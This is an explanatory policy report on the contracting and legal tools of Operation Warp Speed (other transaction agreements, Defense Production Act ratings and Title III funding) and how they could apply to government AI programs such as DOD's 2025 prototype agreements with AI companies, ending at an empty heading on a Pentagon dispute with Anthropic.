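# The legal and contracting tools of Operation Warp Speed and their use for government AI programs

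## What the vaccine program had to do and which law served each step

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) was a joint program of the US health and defense departments to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses, the first of them to be available by January 2021. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Americans received the first authorized shots on December 14, 2020, seven months after the announcement, although by the end of January 2021 the companies had released only 63.7 million doses, according to GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

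The program relied on three legal tools that predated the pandemic: flexible agreements outside normal procurement law, orders that suppliers had to fill before others, and permission to use a medical product before full approval. The first two also apply outside medicine, and some advocates of a larger federal role in artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the program as a model.

### Who ran the program and what it cost

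The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supplied the medical expertise through bodies such as the National Institutes of Health and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office that pays companies to develop medicines and vaccines for emergencies. The Department of Defense (DOD) supplied much of the contracting staff. Its Army Contracting Command and its joint program office for chemical and biological defense handled the vaccine purchases for HHS. The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021 but kept the partnership until the end of that year, when HHS took over the remaining work (GAO, *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS*, 2022).

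By the end of 2020, the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion. The total reached at least $20 billion by March 14, 2021, most of it in awards to six vaccine companies, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). By the end of September 2021, it was at least $29.8 billion. Much of the later money bought more doses of vaccines that already worked. Congress added funds as the program went on. A December 2020 law gave BARDA $19.695 billion for making and buying vaccines, treatments and supplies, and allowed HHS to use it for commitments it had already made, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021).

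### Paying for production before the trials ended

A company that wants to sell a new vaccine has to discover it, test it in people, make the active substance in bulk, fill vials with it and distribute them, normally in roughly that order. In the last and largest test, the phase 3 trial, researchers give tens of thousands of people the vaccine or a placebo and follow them for months. Most vaccine trials fail, so companies put off large investments in manufacturing until they know the result (Bown 2022, *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*).

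OWS paid companies to equip their plants and start production while the trials were still running, so that doses would be ready on the day a vaccine was authorized. If a vaccine failed, the government would bear much of the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls this by its usual name, "at-risk" investment. The term refers to financial risk. Companies combined or overlapped some trial phases, but GAO found that all of them still collected early safety and antibody data from small groups before moving to large trials.

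Officials expected some candidates to fail, and chose six that used three different vaccine technologies. Between March and November 2020, the government awarded an estimated $12.8 billion to develop, manufacture or buy an initial 600 million doses.

The terms divided the risk differently from company to company. Moderna, a start-up that had never brought a product to market, received $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work. In August DOD agreed to buy 100 million doses at $12.25 each and to pay in installments as Moderna reached milestones, whether or not the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized the vaccine. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if the FDA authorized it by January 31, 2021. DOD also took options on 400 million more doses and could end the contract if the vaccine was never authorized.

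Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson), AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi also received milestone payments. Their agreements let the government stop the work and pay for what had already been done. Janssen, for example, could then collect the full price for finished doses and a share of the price for unfinished ones. The government therefore risked much less than the full value of each order.

Pfizer's July 2020 agreement was the exception. The government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, but owed nothing until FDA had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer bore the risk of failure itself and was assured only of a buyer if it succeeded. Moderna's price looks much lower, but by the end of July 2020 the government had also committed about $955 million to Moderna's development work, trials and early manufacturing, according to Bown's list of contracts.

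Federal accounts differ on which other companies received development money. GAO counts all of the six except Pfizer, while the Congressional Research Service names only Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi. GAO's count looks more accurate, since procurement data compiled by ProPublica include a $413.2 million award to AstraZeneca in May 2020 for vaccine development and manufacturing.

Some of the bets did not produce an authorized vaccine in time. By January 2022 FDA had authorized three of the six vaccines, and the government had contracted for 500 million doses of the other three. In March 2021, poor manufacturing practices also led to a four-month shutdown of a plant where the contractor Emergent BioSolutions made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. Roughly 300 million doses from the plant reportedly went to waste.

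Even with these losses, the government may have spent too little. Bown cites modeling by Ahuja and colleagues (2021) which suggests that the United States should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 candidates. Bown also finds that officials kept their contractual promises to the companies whose vaccines FDA had not authorized. Keeping those promises matters for any later program of this kind, because a company will build early only if it trusts the government to pay.

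### Three delays and the tool used against each

For the program to move quickly, the government had to reach agreements with the companies as well as fund them, the companies had to find equipment and materials that were in demand worldwide, and FDA had to allow the vaccines to be used.

The first delay was contracting. A federal agency usually buys through a procurement contract, which must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and related statutes on matters such as who owns inventions. An other transaction agreement (OT agreement) is a binding federal agreement exempt from that regulation, so the two sides can negotiate terms that suit the project. Agencies cited fast awards as a major reason for using OT agreements. Only agencies authorized by Congress may sign them, and the nonprofit KEI (2020) counted 11 such departments and agencies. DOD signed most of its vaccine agreements through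 a consortium management firm, a company that administers a group of potential suppliers.

Second, the program had to obtain scarce inputs. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. A supplier ordinarily decides which orders to fill first, within the limits of its contracts, and can be sued for damages if it breaks one customer's contract to serve another. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the government put a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then fill that order before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, and the law protects it against claims from customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

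The next step was approval by FDA, which must ordinarily license a vaccine before a company can market it in the United States. During a declared emergency, an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) can allow the use of an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one. An EUA requires a lower standard of evidence than a license does.

An OT agreement exempts the government from its own buying rules, and an EUA lets a company sell a product it would otherwise be banned from selling. A priority rating instead imposes a duty on suppliers, some of whom may never have dealt with the government, and part of the burden falls on their other customers. When a rated vaccine order reached Catalent, a company that fills vials under contract, Catalent had to break its agreement to fill vials of a drug for thyroid eye disease.

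### The six companies

The table compares the tools used for each company. GAO states that five of the six companies had OT agreements and the sixth had an ordinary procurement contract. GAO does not name the sixth, but Moderna's contract contains standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The rating dates come from Bown.

| Company | Purchase agreement in 2020 | Priority rating | First US authorization, as of January 11, 2022 |
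|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | OT agreement (July); procurement contract (December) | December 22, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | Procurement contract (August) | September 8, 2020 | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | OT agreement (August) | September 21, 2020 | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | OT agreement, then a procurement contract (both October) | October 28, 2020 | None |
| Novavax | OT agreement (July) | September 10, 2020 | None |
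| Sanofi | OT agreement (July) | Rated, but date of rating not listed | None |

Pfizer had the least help from the program but was the first company to have its vaccine authorized. It took no federal development money and refused a rated contract in July 2020, so it had no priority rating until eleven days after FDA authorized the vaccine. Neither at-risk payments nor a rating was therefore essential to getting a vaccine authorized.

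But Pfizer was unusually well placed to do without them. It made the vaccine in its own plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan, and freed space there by moving production of existing medicines to outside contractors. Its German partner, BioNTech, received €475 million from the European Union and the German government for late-stage trials and for manufacturing in Europe. A start-up like Moderna had no such network. Yet by mid-December 2020 Pfizer's chief executive was asking for DPA help. Bown suggests this was perhaps because the rated vaccines had priority for scarce inputs. The rating seems to have mattered more for making a vaccine in quantity than for getting it authorized.

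DOD bought Moderna's vaccine, which FDA authorized a week after Pfizer's, under ordinary procurement law. It made the milestone payments under a standard clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Where the standard terms were too slow, DOD changed them, cutting the period for which the government could order work to stop from the usual 90 days to 30. An agency could therefore pay at risk, and quickly, without an OT agreement. It is harder to know whether the other companies would have accepted procurement terms. GAO notes that OT agreements can attract firms that avoid federal business because of its standard requirements.

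Janssen, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi all had OT agreements, milestone payments and priority ratings, but of the four, only Janssen had an authorized vaccine by January 2022. Legal tools could shorten the waiting around a trial but could not change its result. Pfizer's vaccine was authorized without a priority rating and Moderna's without an OT agreement, but both, like Janssen's, first reached the public under an EUA. FDA first licensed a Covid-19 vaccine, Pfizer's, on August 23, 2021, more than eight months after the first authorization.

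Comparing the six companies is a poor way to measure the effect of the ratings or the OT agreements, because the companies differed so much in size and experience and there is no 2020 without those tools to compare against. Moderna, Janssen and Novavax also received their ratings by amendment, between four and nine weeks after signing their purchase agreements, so the ratings cannot explain how those companies got started.

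### The program as a model for AI

Proposals to apply the OWS approach to AI have mostly concerned compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electric power needed to train and run AI models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the federal government to use DPA powers to ease permitting and supply shortages for data centers and power plants. It cites OWS as proof that the government can speed up a technology, saying the first Covid-19 vaccine took nine months "thanks to Operation Warp Speed." However, the first vaccine FDA authorized was Pfizer's, and Pfizer received little from the program beyond a guaranteed sale. An opinion piece in C3 News Magazine urges the Department of Energy to use both OT agreements and the DPA for AI data centers. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes a wider program. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed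 for AI* (2025), Laye calls on the government to set goals and tests for an AI system that automates AI research, fund some of the work, coordinate compute and protect it from foreign spies. Laye's list includes no promise to buy the result, which was the one commitment OWS made to all six companies. For safety work, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* follows a different precedent and proposes highly secure, government-owned data centers. None of these proposals centers on buying AI for the government's own use, although that is closest to what OT agreements did for vaccines.

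## Signing agreements quickly: other transactions for vaccines and for AI

An OT agreement lets an agency and a company start from a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) puts it. They can, for example, omit the requirement for special accounting systems that a procurement contract may include. The purposes for which Congress allows such agreements vary by agency.

### Who may sign, and for what

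At HHS, some programs of the National Institutes of Health can sign OT agreements. The preparedness office that includes BARDA can too, but only for advanced research and development of medical products such as vaccines. DOD can also sign them for prototypes and production. In addition, DOD had contracting staff available, while the pandemic had overwhelmed the contracting staff at HHS. For both reasons, HHS turned to DOD for the large vaccine agreements.

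DOD's power to sign other transactions comes from two sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research (U.S. Code, 2021). Section 4022 covers prototypes and the production that follows them. The vaccine agreements used section 4022, which was then numbered 2371b.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the official title of section 4022, a project must be directly relevant to the effectiveness of DOD personnel or to improving military equipment. Officials must hold a competition where practicable. The project must also meet one of four conditions:

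- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- At least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government.
- The senior procurement executive, a top contracting official, finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

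Even a very large company counts as a nontraditional contractor if it has gone a year without DOD work that is subject to the full federal cost accounting standards.

Expensive prototypes need approval from more senior officials. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, loosened these rules for the Covid-19 response, and Congress changed them again in December 2024.

| Expected cost of prototype | Ordinary rule in 2020 | CARES Act waiver | Rule since December 2024 |
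|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Senior procurement executive approves | Executive may delegate approval | Head of the contracting office approves |
| Over $500 million | An under secretary of defense approves; Congress gets 30 days' notice | Under secretary may delegate approval; notice may follow the award | Senior procurement executive approves; Congress gets 30 days' notice |

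DOD used both waivers for all five of its vaccine agreements. The Army's senior procurement executive approved the agreements in place of an under secretary, and DOD notified the congressional defense committees within a week after each award. The 2024 change made approval at that level standard. A large AI prototype agreement would therefore not need higher-level approval than the vaccine agreements did, but DOD would have to notify Congress a month in advance.

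The defense act of December 2025 did not change the substance of section 4022. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the statute updated in September 2026, lists only a corrected spelling of "Under Secretary." Other parts of the act matter more. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the officials who manage groups of defense programs must now give priority to section 4022 prototypes and commercial products where practical. The act also exempts nontraditional contractors from many accounting and pricing rules under ordinary DOD contracts, which removes one of their reasons for insisting on an OT agreement. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports that the act also widens the use of commercial solutions openings, in which an agency describes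 a problem and companies propose ways to solve it. The House draft for the following year, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, would further amend OT authority.

### The route through ATI

The Army had much of the paperwork in place before the pandemic. In April 2016 it signed a 20-year base agreement with a consortium of companies and research institutions working on medical defense. The agreement had an estimated ceiling of $10 billion and covered drugs, diagnostics and other medical technology for military personnel. Advanced Technology International (ATI), a consortium management firm, negotiated and administered it on the members' behalf.

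To start a project, the Army sends ATI a request for proposals, and ATI distributes it to the members. ATI checks that their proposals are complete and forwards them to the government, which picks the winners and decides how much each will receive. Each winner negotiates a project agreement with the Army, starting from the terms in the base agreement, and is paid through ATI.

Janssen, Sanofi, Novavax and Pfizer received their 2020 vaccine agreements this way, as did Regeneron for a Covid-19 treatment. The five awards took an average of 45 days. AstraZeneca instead signed a development agreement with BARDA's parent office in May 2020, and the Army replaced it in October with its own $1.2 billion agreement.

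### How 100 million doses became a prototype

All five of the Army's agreements were for prototypes, although Pfizer's alone called for 100 million doses. In 2020 the statute did not define "prototype." Under DOD's 2017 guidance, the term included pilots and demonstrations that evaluate "technical or manufacturing feasibility." On that reading, the vaccine companies were producing the doses to demonstrate that they could manufacture at scale. The reading was generous, since the government intended to use the doses and most of them would go to civilians.

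Congress has since written a broad definition into section 4022. It includes pilots, new defense uses of commercial technology and demonstrations of "operational utility."

Calling such a large order a prototype caused a problem later. DOD may award a follow-on production agreement or contract without a new competition, but only if it chose the participants competitively and they have successfully completed the prototype. When DOD wanted more of Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million doses, so its prototype was unfinished. DOD instead bought the next 200 million doses under procurement contracts worth $4 billion. As of March 2021, it had not signed a follow-on production OT agreement for any vaccine.

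A smaller prototype would have let DOD move to production sooner. For instance, DOD could have defined the prototype as the first few million doses that met FDA's manufacturing standards.

### Whether the agreements were faster

GAO's 2021 audit covered seven vaccine agreements, five signed by DOD and two by HHS, with obligations of $8.9 billion. One predated the pandemic. The other six took a median of 54 days from solicitation to award, ranging from 27 days to about eight months. In an earlier sample of 11 DOD prototype agreements, the median was nearly ten months.

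The comparison is weak evidence about OT agreements as such, because both samples are small and everyone involved was in a hurry in 2020. GAO had also found a median award time of about nine months for 129 procurement contracts related to weapons systems, slightly less than for the earlier prototype agreements. Officials at DOD and the Transportation Security Administration told GAO that OT agreements are not always faster to award.

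Some of the time saved in 2020 came from methods that do not require OT authority. The Army let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start work before it had settled terms such as total cost and the scope of clinical trials. It completed the terms in December 2020, two to five months after the awards. Procurement law also allows work to begin before terms are final, within limits on time and money that the CARES Act let DOD waive.

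There is better evidence that OT agreements save time when a project changes direction. HHS had signed an agreement with Janssen in 2017 for other vaccines and added Covid-19 to it, which a senior official said would have been impossible under a procurement contract. Under an agreement with Regeneron, HHS could drop weak drug candidates and add a promising one immediately, which it estimated saved up to nine months. These are the agency's own judgments, but they fit the rules, since a procurement contract may need a new competition when its scope changes. AI projects are likely to change direction often, so this flexibility may matter more for them than the speed of the first signature.

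### Secrecy, patents and ATI's share

Critics objected that the public could see so little of the agreements. NPR reported in September 2020 that OWS had routed more than $6 billion through ATI instead of contracting directly with vaccine makers, which could keep the terms out of view. KEI (Knowledge Ecology International) argued that OT agreements remove public protections on price, access and competition. One such protection is the Bayh-Dole Act, which sometimes lets the government license a federally funded invention to other manufacturers. The Act covers contracts and grants, but the government has those rights under an OT agreement only if the parties write them in.

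Agencies said they wanted the flexibility. Their written justifications for four of the vaccine agreements cited the ability to tailor terms, and DOD officials gave custom intellectual property rights as an example. HHS officials said many biomedical firms will not accept the standard conditions. That explains why the agencies made concessions, but it does not show that they got enough in return. HHS made the May 2020 award to AstraZeneca before settling what intellectual property rights the government would receive.

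ATI's defense is stronger. The federal procurement database recorded $7.2 billion in Covid-19 awards to ATI, and the firm's staff complained that this made it look as if ATI had kept billions. The government, not ATI, chose the companies that received awards, and GAO found that nearly all the money went to five pharmaceutical companies. ATI kept about 0.12%, or roughly $9 million, and waived its fixed fee on the Covid-19 awards.

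However, the same figures support the complaint about secrecy. The database listed the $7.2 billion under ATI's name rather than the names of the companies that did the work, though ATI's websites gave some of the missing information. Agencies also failed to correctly identify at least $1.6 billion of their $12.5 billion in Covid-19 OT spending.

GAO was also concerned about oversight. A firm that handles proposals and negotiates terms works close to decisions that only federal employees may make. DOD had not documented how it would manage that risk for the six ATI-managed agreements that GAO reviewed.

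### A cloud computing agreement that went too far

GAO's decision in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) shows how an agency can lose its right to skip a competition. In 2017 the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, wanted to transfer its old software to a commercial cloud. DOD's innovation unit published a notice, received 21 proposals and helped choose REAN Cloud. In May the Army signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement to move six applications. In August it added work on moving larger groups of systems, which raised the total to about $9 million.

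In February 2018, before the added work was finished, the Army gave REAN a production agreement without competition. The agreement was worth up to $950 million, and other parts of DOD could use it. Oracle, a rival, protested. DOD cut the maximum value to $65 million and limited the work to the Transportation Command, but Oracle continued its protest.

GAO rejected Oracle's argument that moving software to a commercial cloud was too ordinary to be a prototype. But it ruled that the Army had no authority to award the production agreement, because the prototype agreement did not mention follow-on production and REAN had not completed the prototype. The Army argued that REAN had finished the parts the Army now wanted to buy. GAO answered that the August work had become part of the prototype, so REAN had to finish that too. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

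Congress has since loosened the rule on notice. A 2022 amendment allows follow-on production even if the original request for proposals did not mention it, and a 2024 amendment allows separate follow-on awards. These changes weaken GAO's objection to the missing follow-on provision, though an agency would still be wise to include one in the prototype agreement. The requirement to finish the prototype remains, but for a consortium, DOD may treat each project as complete on its own, so one member need not wait for the others.

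An OT prototype project can meet the requirements for a follow-on contract without competition. In June 2025 the Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton such a contract, worth up to $96 million, for wireless networks on ships.

Competitors have limited ways to challenge an OT agreement. GAO generally does not hear protests about who won one, only protests that the agency lacked the authority to use one, which is how Oracle got a hearing. Companies have also gone to the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges have disagreed about when they can hear such cases. The December 2025 defense act discourages weak protests of ordinary DOD contracts. If the company already doing the work protests the award of the next contract, DOD may withhold up to 5% of the company's payments, and the company forfeits the money if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear which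 protests the provision covers.

### The 2025 agreements with AI companies

DOD has already used section 4022 to work with leading AI companies. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced a prototype OT agreement with OpenAI, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, worth $200 million. OpenAI was to develop prototypes by July 2026 for "warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means office work. On July 14, DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO (2025)). The companies would build "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with some independence. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, and Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that all four awards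 took this form.

The agreements easily meet the statute's requirements. OpenAI calls its project a "pilot program," and the definition of a prototype now includes pilots. The award record lists OpenAI as a large business but also as a nontraditional contractor, which meets one of the four conditions. DOD's AI office signed the agreement itself, so the public record names OpenAI rather than a consortium management firm.

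The recorded commitments are much smaller than the headline figures. DOD committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, 1% of the announced value. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the one-year schedule was unusually short for a large Pentagon technology award. But by March 31, 2026, DOD had extended the agreement to June 2027 and its recorded value had grown by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a private site's copy of federal award data. The site's pages for Anthropic (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*) and Google (HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*) also showed about $2 million each in October 2025. US Cyber Command's separate agreement with OpenAI, for training on an AI platform, was larger at $3.5 million (HigherGov's *HB00012690001*). GAO's findings on the vaccine data suggest that such records may be incomplete.

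On this evidence, DOD copied the form of the vaccine agreements but left out their main commitment. The government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion if it delivered an authorized vaccine. A $200 million ceiling only limits what DOD may spend, so it gives a company little reason to build anything in advance.

OpenAI later won a Pentagon contract to supply models for classified operations, according to a news report on LexisNexis, while a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 disrupted Anthropic's government business. The government did not need an OT agreement to buy ChatGPT for civilian agencies because it was a finished product. Those agencies can buy it through an ordinary federal purchasing schedule for $1 per agency, under a deal announced by the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025).

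If DOD wants to move from an AI prototype to production without a new competition, it will have to decide when the prototype is complete. AI companies replace their models every few months, and officials will be tempted to keep adding tasks. In the Oracle case, added tasks left the prototype unfinished. A narrow test would be safer, such as whether the system can process a set number of supply requests at an agreed error rate.

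### Paying for AI safety research

The published aim of the four 2025 agreements is to put AI to use, but the same law could support research on making it safe. A project can meet section 4022's conditions on participants and funding if a nonprofit research institution has a significant role, or if a foundation or company pays a third of the cost. Relevance to DOD is harder to establish. A tool that detects when a military AI agent exceeds its instructions would qualify easily, while general research on how models work would fit better under section 4021.

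Of the civilian agencies GAO examined, the Department of Homeland Security has the most freedom to use OT agreements. It can use them for research and prototypes across the department, and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction had unrestricted authority to use them for its mission. That mission could include testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons. The National Institutes of Health could use OT agreements to support work tied to its health programs, but BARDA's authority is probably too narrow for anything beyond medical products. The Department of Energy also has OT authority, and its national laboratories have the computers and technical staff for large experiments. An agency without OT authority would have to use grants or procurement contracts, or ask Congress for the authority.

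A smaller Covid-19 project is a closer model for safety research than the vaccine purchases are. In 2020 the Army paid seven organizations, including Fitbit and the University of California, San Francisco, to develop wearable devices that could detect infection. Each received between $1.8 million and $5.2 million through another consortium managed by ATI. Nonmembers could apply, and had to join the consortium only if they won.

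ATI received about $885,000 on top of the awards for running the $19.2 million project. That is nearly 5% of the awards, compared with the 0.12% it kept from the vaccine money. For a program of many small research awards, 5% is the more realistic figure to budget for.

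## Getting scarce supplies first: priority ratings for vaccines and for compute

A federal agreement binds only the company that signs it. The vaccine makers still had to buy filters, bags and chemicals from suppliers with other customers, and anyone building a data center has to wait for chips and transformers. Title I of the DPA lets the government require suppliers to fill a particular order before others.

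### How a rated order works

The president has delegated the rating power to several departments, each with its own rules. HHS's rules cover health supplies and governed many of the vaccine contracts. The Commerce Department's cover most industrial goods, and the Energy Department's cover fuel and electricity. These three sets of rules are very similar.

A supplier must fill a DO order before any unrated order, and a DX order before both. DX ratings need Cabinet-level approval. In 2018 only 13 defense programs had one, including the Minuteman III missile and Air Force One. The vaccine contracts had DO ratings, according to Bown. Most rated orders are routine, and DOD places an estimated 300,000 a year. But HHS officials and drug companies had little experience with them before 2020.

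A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it. Because each supplier passes the rating on to the next, officials do not need to identify every supplier. Nobody may charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or use a rating to get more than the order requires. Violators can be fined or jailed.

A supplier must reject a rated order if earlier orders of equal or higher rank would prevent it from delivering on time. Under the Commerce rules, it may also reject the order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item.

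An ordinary rating does not cover production equipment, construction equipment or goods for expanding a plant, which need separate approval. Pfizer's rating of December 2020 covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies, and in February 2021 the Biden administration had to extend it to filling pumps and filtration units. This limit matters more for AI than for vaccines, because most of what a data center needs is equipment.

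### What the ratings did for vaccines

Between March 2020 and September 2021, the government signed 17 rated contracts for vaccines and treatments and another 20 for vaccine supplies, according to GAO figures that Bown cites. When Pfizer refused a rating, the government did not impose one, and it might have struggled to do so because nobody yet supplied a Covid-19 vaccine. Because of the refusal, officials also knew less about Pfizer's suppliers and were less prepared when the company asked for help in December 2020.

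Officials spent much of their time rationing supplies, although the priority rating system was meant to work without their intervention. The head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier of vaccine materials, described nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors" about who should get what.

By the end of February 2021, US plants had supplied 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's, more doses of the leading Western vaccines than plants in any other country. Bown partly credits early federal investment, some of it under rated contracts. The effect of the ratings themselves is hard to isolate, since Pfizer had held one for only about ten weeks.

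The harm is also hard to measure, because it fell on people outside the program. Moderna and Johnson & Johnson had both hired Catalent to fill vaccine vials in Indiana, and Catalent had to put aside Tepezza, Horizon's drug for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020 Horizon announced a shortage of Tepezza, then the only drug FDA had approved for the disease.

The DPA protected Catalent from a claim for damages, so Horizon and its patients bore the loss. The price the government paid for vaccines did not include that loss, which made the rating look less harmful than it was. Bown notes that nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke for the same reason.

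### Why a rating may not increase supply

A rating changes who gets an item first but does not directly increase the number made, and Bown argues that it can even hold production down. When demand jumps, a supplier normally raises its price, which helps pay for a new production line. If the supplier expects to fill rated orders for a long time at too low a price, it has less reason to build one.

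Shortages persisted. In May 2021 ABEC, which makes giant bags for growing vaccine ingredients, quoted a wait of 16 to 18 weeks. Many customers said they were waiting 10 to 12 months for bags.

But there is little evidence that ratings caused this, and Bown seems right to present the effect as a possibility. Demand had risen enormously, and some companies had narrowed their choice of suppliers. AstraZeneca's partners, for example, planned to use the same equipment and materials in 20 plants around the world. The rules also bar suppliers from charging rated customers more than others, but suppliers can still raise prices for everyone. And several large suppliers, including MilliporeSigma, Pall and Thermo Fisher, announced expansions in late 2020 and 2021.

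The government also could not have ordered vaccine companies to expand. Bown reads the HHS rules as requiring a company to supply only as much as it had provided in the previous two years.

### Complaints from abroad

The ratings were for US government orders. In December 2020 a senior OWS lawyer said officials had to ensure that companies used the DPA only for those orders, even if they also sold vaccines elsewhere. Foreign plants often relied on the same American suppliers.

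In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's largest vaccine maker, accused the United States of an "export embargo." French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar charge. Both were wrong, since the United States had not banned exports and American suppliers kept shipping materials to India. But foreign manufacturers that missed their targets could blame the Defense Production Act (DPA), and US officials knew too little about foreign plants' needs to share scarce supplies well.

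On June 4, 2021, the government removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, partly because of this pressure. The FDA had not authorized any of their vaccines, so the United States gave up little.

### A rated order for a gas turbine

Suppose the Department of Energy wants a scarce gas turbine for a power plant serving a data center on federal land. The Institute for Progress has urged the government to use the DPA against such shortages.

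The defense purpose is easier to show for the power plant than for the data center, because the DPA's definition of national defense expressly includes energy production and construction. A data center would have to qualify through a military program or as critical infrastructure.

The Commerce rules would apply, because a turbine is an industrial product even though it generates electricity. Private energy projects can also seek priority under these rules. The Energy Department decides whether a project would help maximize domestic energy supplies and whether the equipment is essential to the project, and Commerce decides whether the equipment is scarce.

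Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers have reserved much of their production years ahead. A rating could move the government's order forward, but the buyer that lost its place might be a utility that supplies homes and hospitals. That utility could seek a rating on the same grounds. A supplier cannot accept a new DO-rated order that would delay one it has already accepted, so ratings become less useful as more buyers obtain them.

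GE Vernova builds large turbines in South Carolina, where a rating has full legal force. Large transformers are harder to secure, because the United States imports most of them and a rating does not bind a foreign company's factory abroad. The government can pressure an American company with foreign plants, as it did in April 2020 when it used the DPA to make 3M ship 167 million respirators from China to the United States. But several leading transformer makers are headquartered in Europe or Asia.

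### A rated order for AI chips

A 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University proposed using the DPA for AI chips. An order for 10,000 Nvidia chips from a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons would have a clear defense purpose. That purpose would be much weaker if the chips were for a private company's commercial model.

The Commerce rules would again apply, and Nvidia would have little ground to refuse the order, since it sells millions of such chips. The order would slightly delay deliveries to cloud companies and AI developers, which, like Horizon, could not recover damages from their supplier.

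Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with memory that comes largely from South Korea. Nvidia would have to include the government's priority rating in its orders to TSMC, but TSMC's Taiwanese factories would have no duty under US law to honor it. The rating would therefore determine who received the chips Nvidia already expected, but it would not increase the supply. A much larger order would also delay chips for foreign buyers, which would probably lead to complaints like those of 2021.

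Title I also covers services, so an agency could instead place a rated order for computing time with a cloud company, whose chips would already be running in the United States. However, the company would immediately have to turn away or delay other customers.

A company that makes chips only for itself has a better defense. Under the Commerce rules, a supplier may refuse a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold. The same rule could protect an AI model that a company uses internally and has never released.

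### When Title III money is the better tool

When every factory is full, the government needs to expand production, and Title III lets it offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to do so. A purchase commitment would assure a transformer maker of a buyer if it succeeded, as OWS did for Pfizer. In October 2020 the government paid Cytiva, a main supplier to several vaccine companies, $32 million to expand. Bown thinks this was probably too little, and that officials did not yet know which other inputs would run short.

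Expanding production is slow, even in an emergency. In March 2021 Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under a rated contract. Merck's plant for filling vials took seven months to start operating, and its plant for the active substance produced nothing that year. A rating suits a shortage that has to be solved this month. Title III is a better fit when the shortage will last for years, as the shortage of power equipment seems likely to.

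Under Title III, the president must usually determine that the product is essential to national defense. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall also need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although the president can waive some requirements in an emergency.

The Trump administration has used Title III heavily for energy. In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for DPA purchases, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes several of the awards that followed. Coal received the most, with up to $425 million for 13 power plants and up to $75 million for an export terminal in California. The Energy Department also offered up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million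 for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Refineries were to receive up to $150 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

One of the president's 2026 determinations names transformers, transmission lines and conductors as essential to national defense, which is one of the legal steps the government would need to take to subsidize a transformer factory. But none of these awards went to a factory that makes transformers or turbines. The power lines and coal plants may help data centers get electricity, although Roll Call reports that the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind for the money.

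### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

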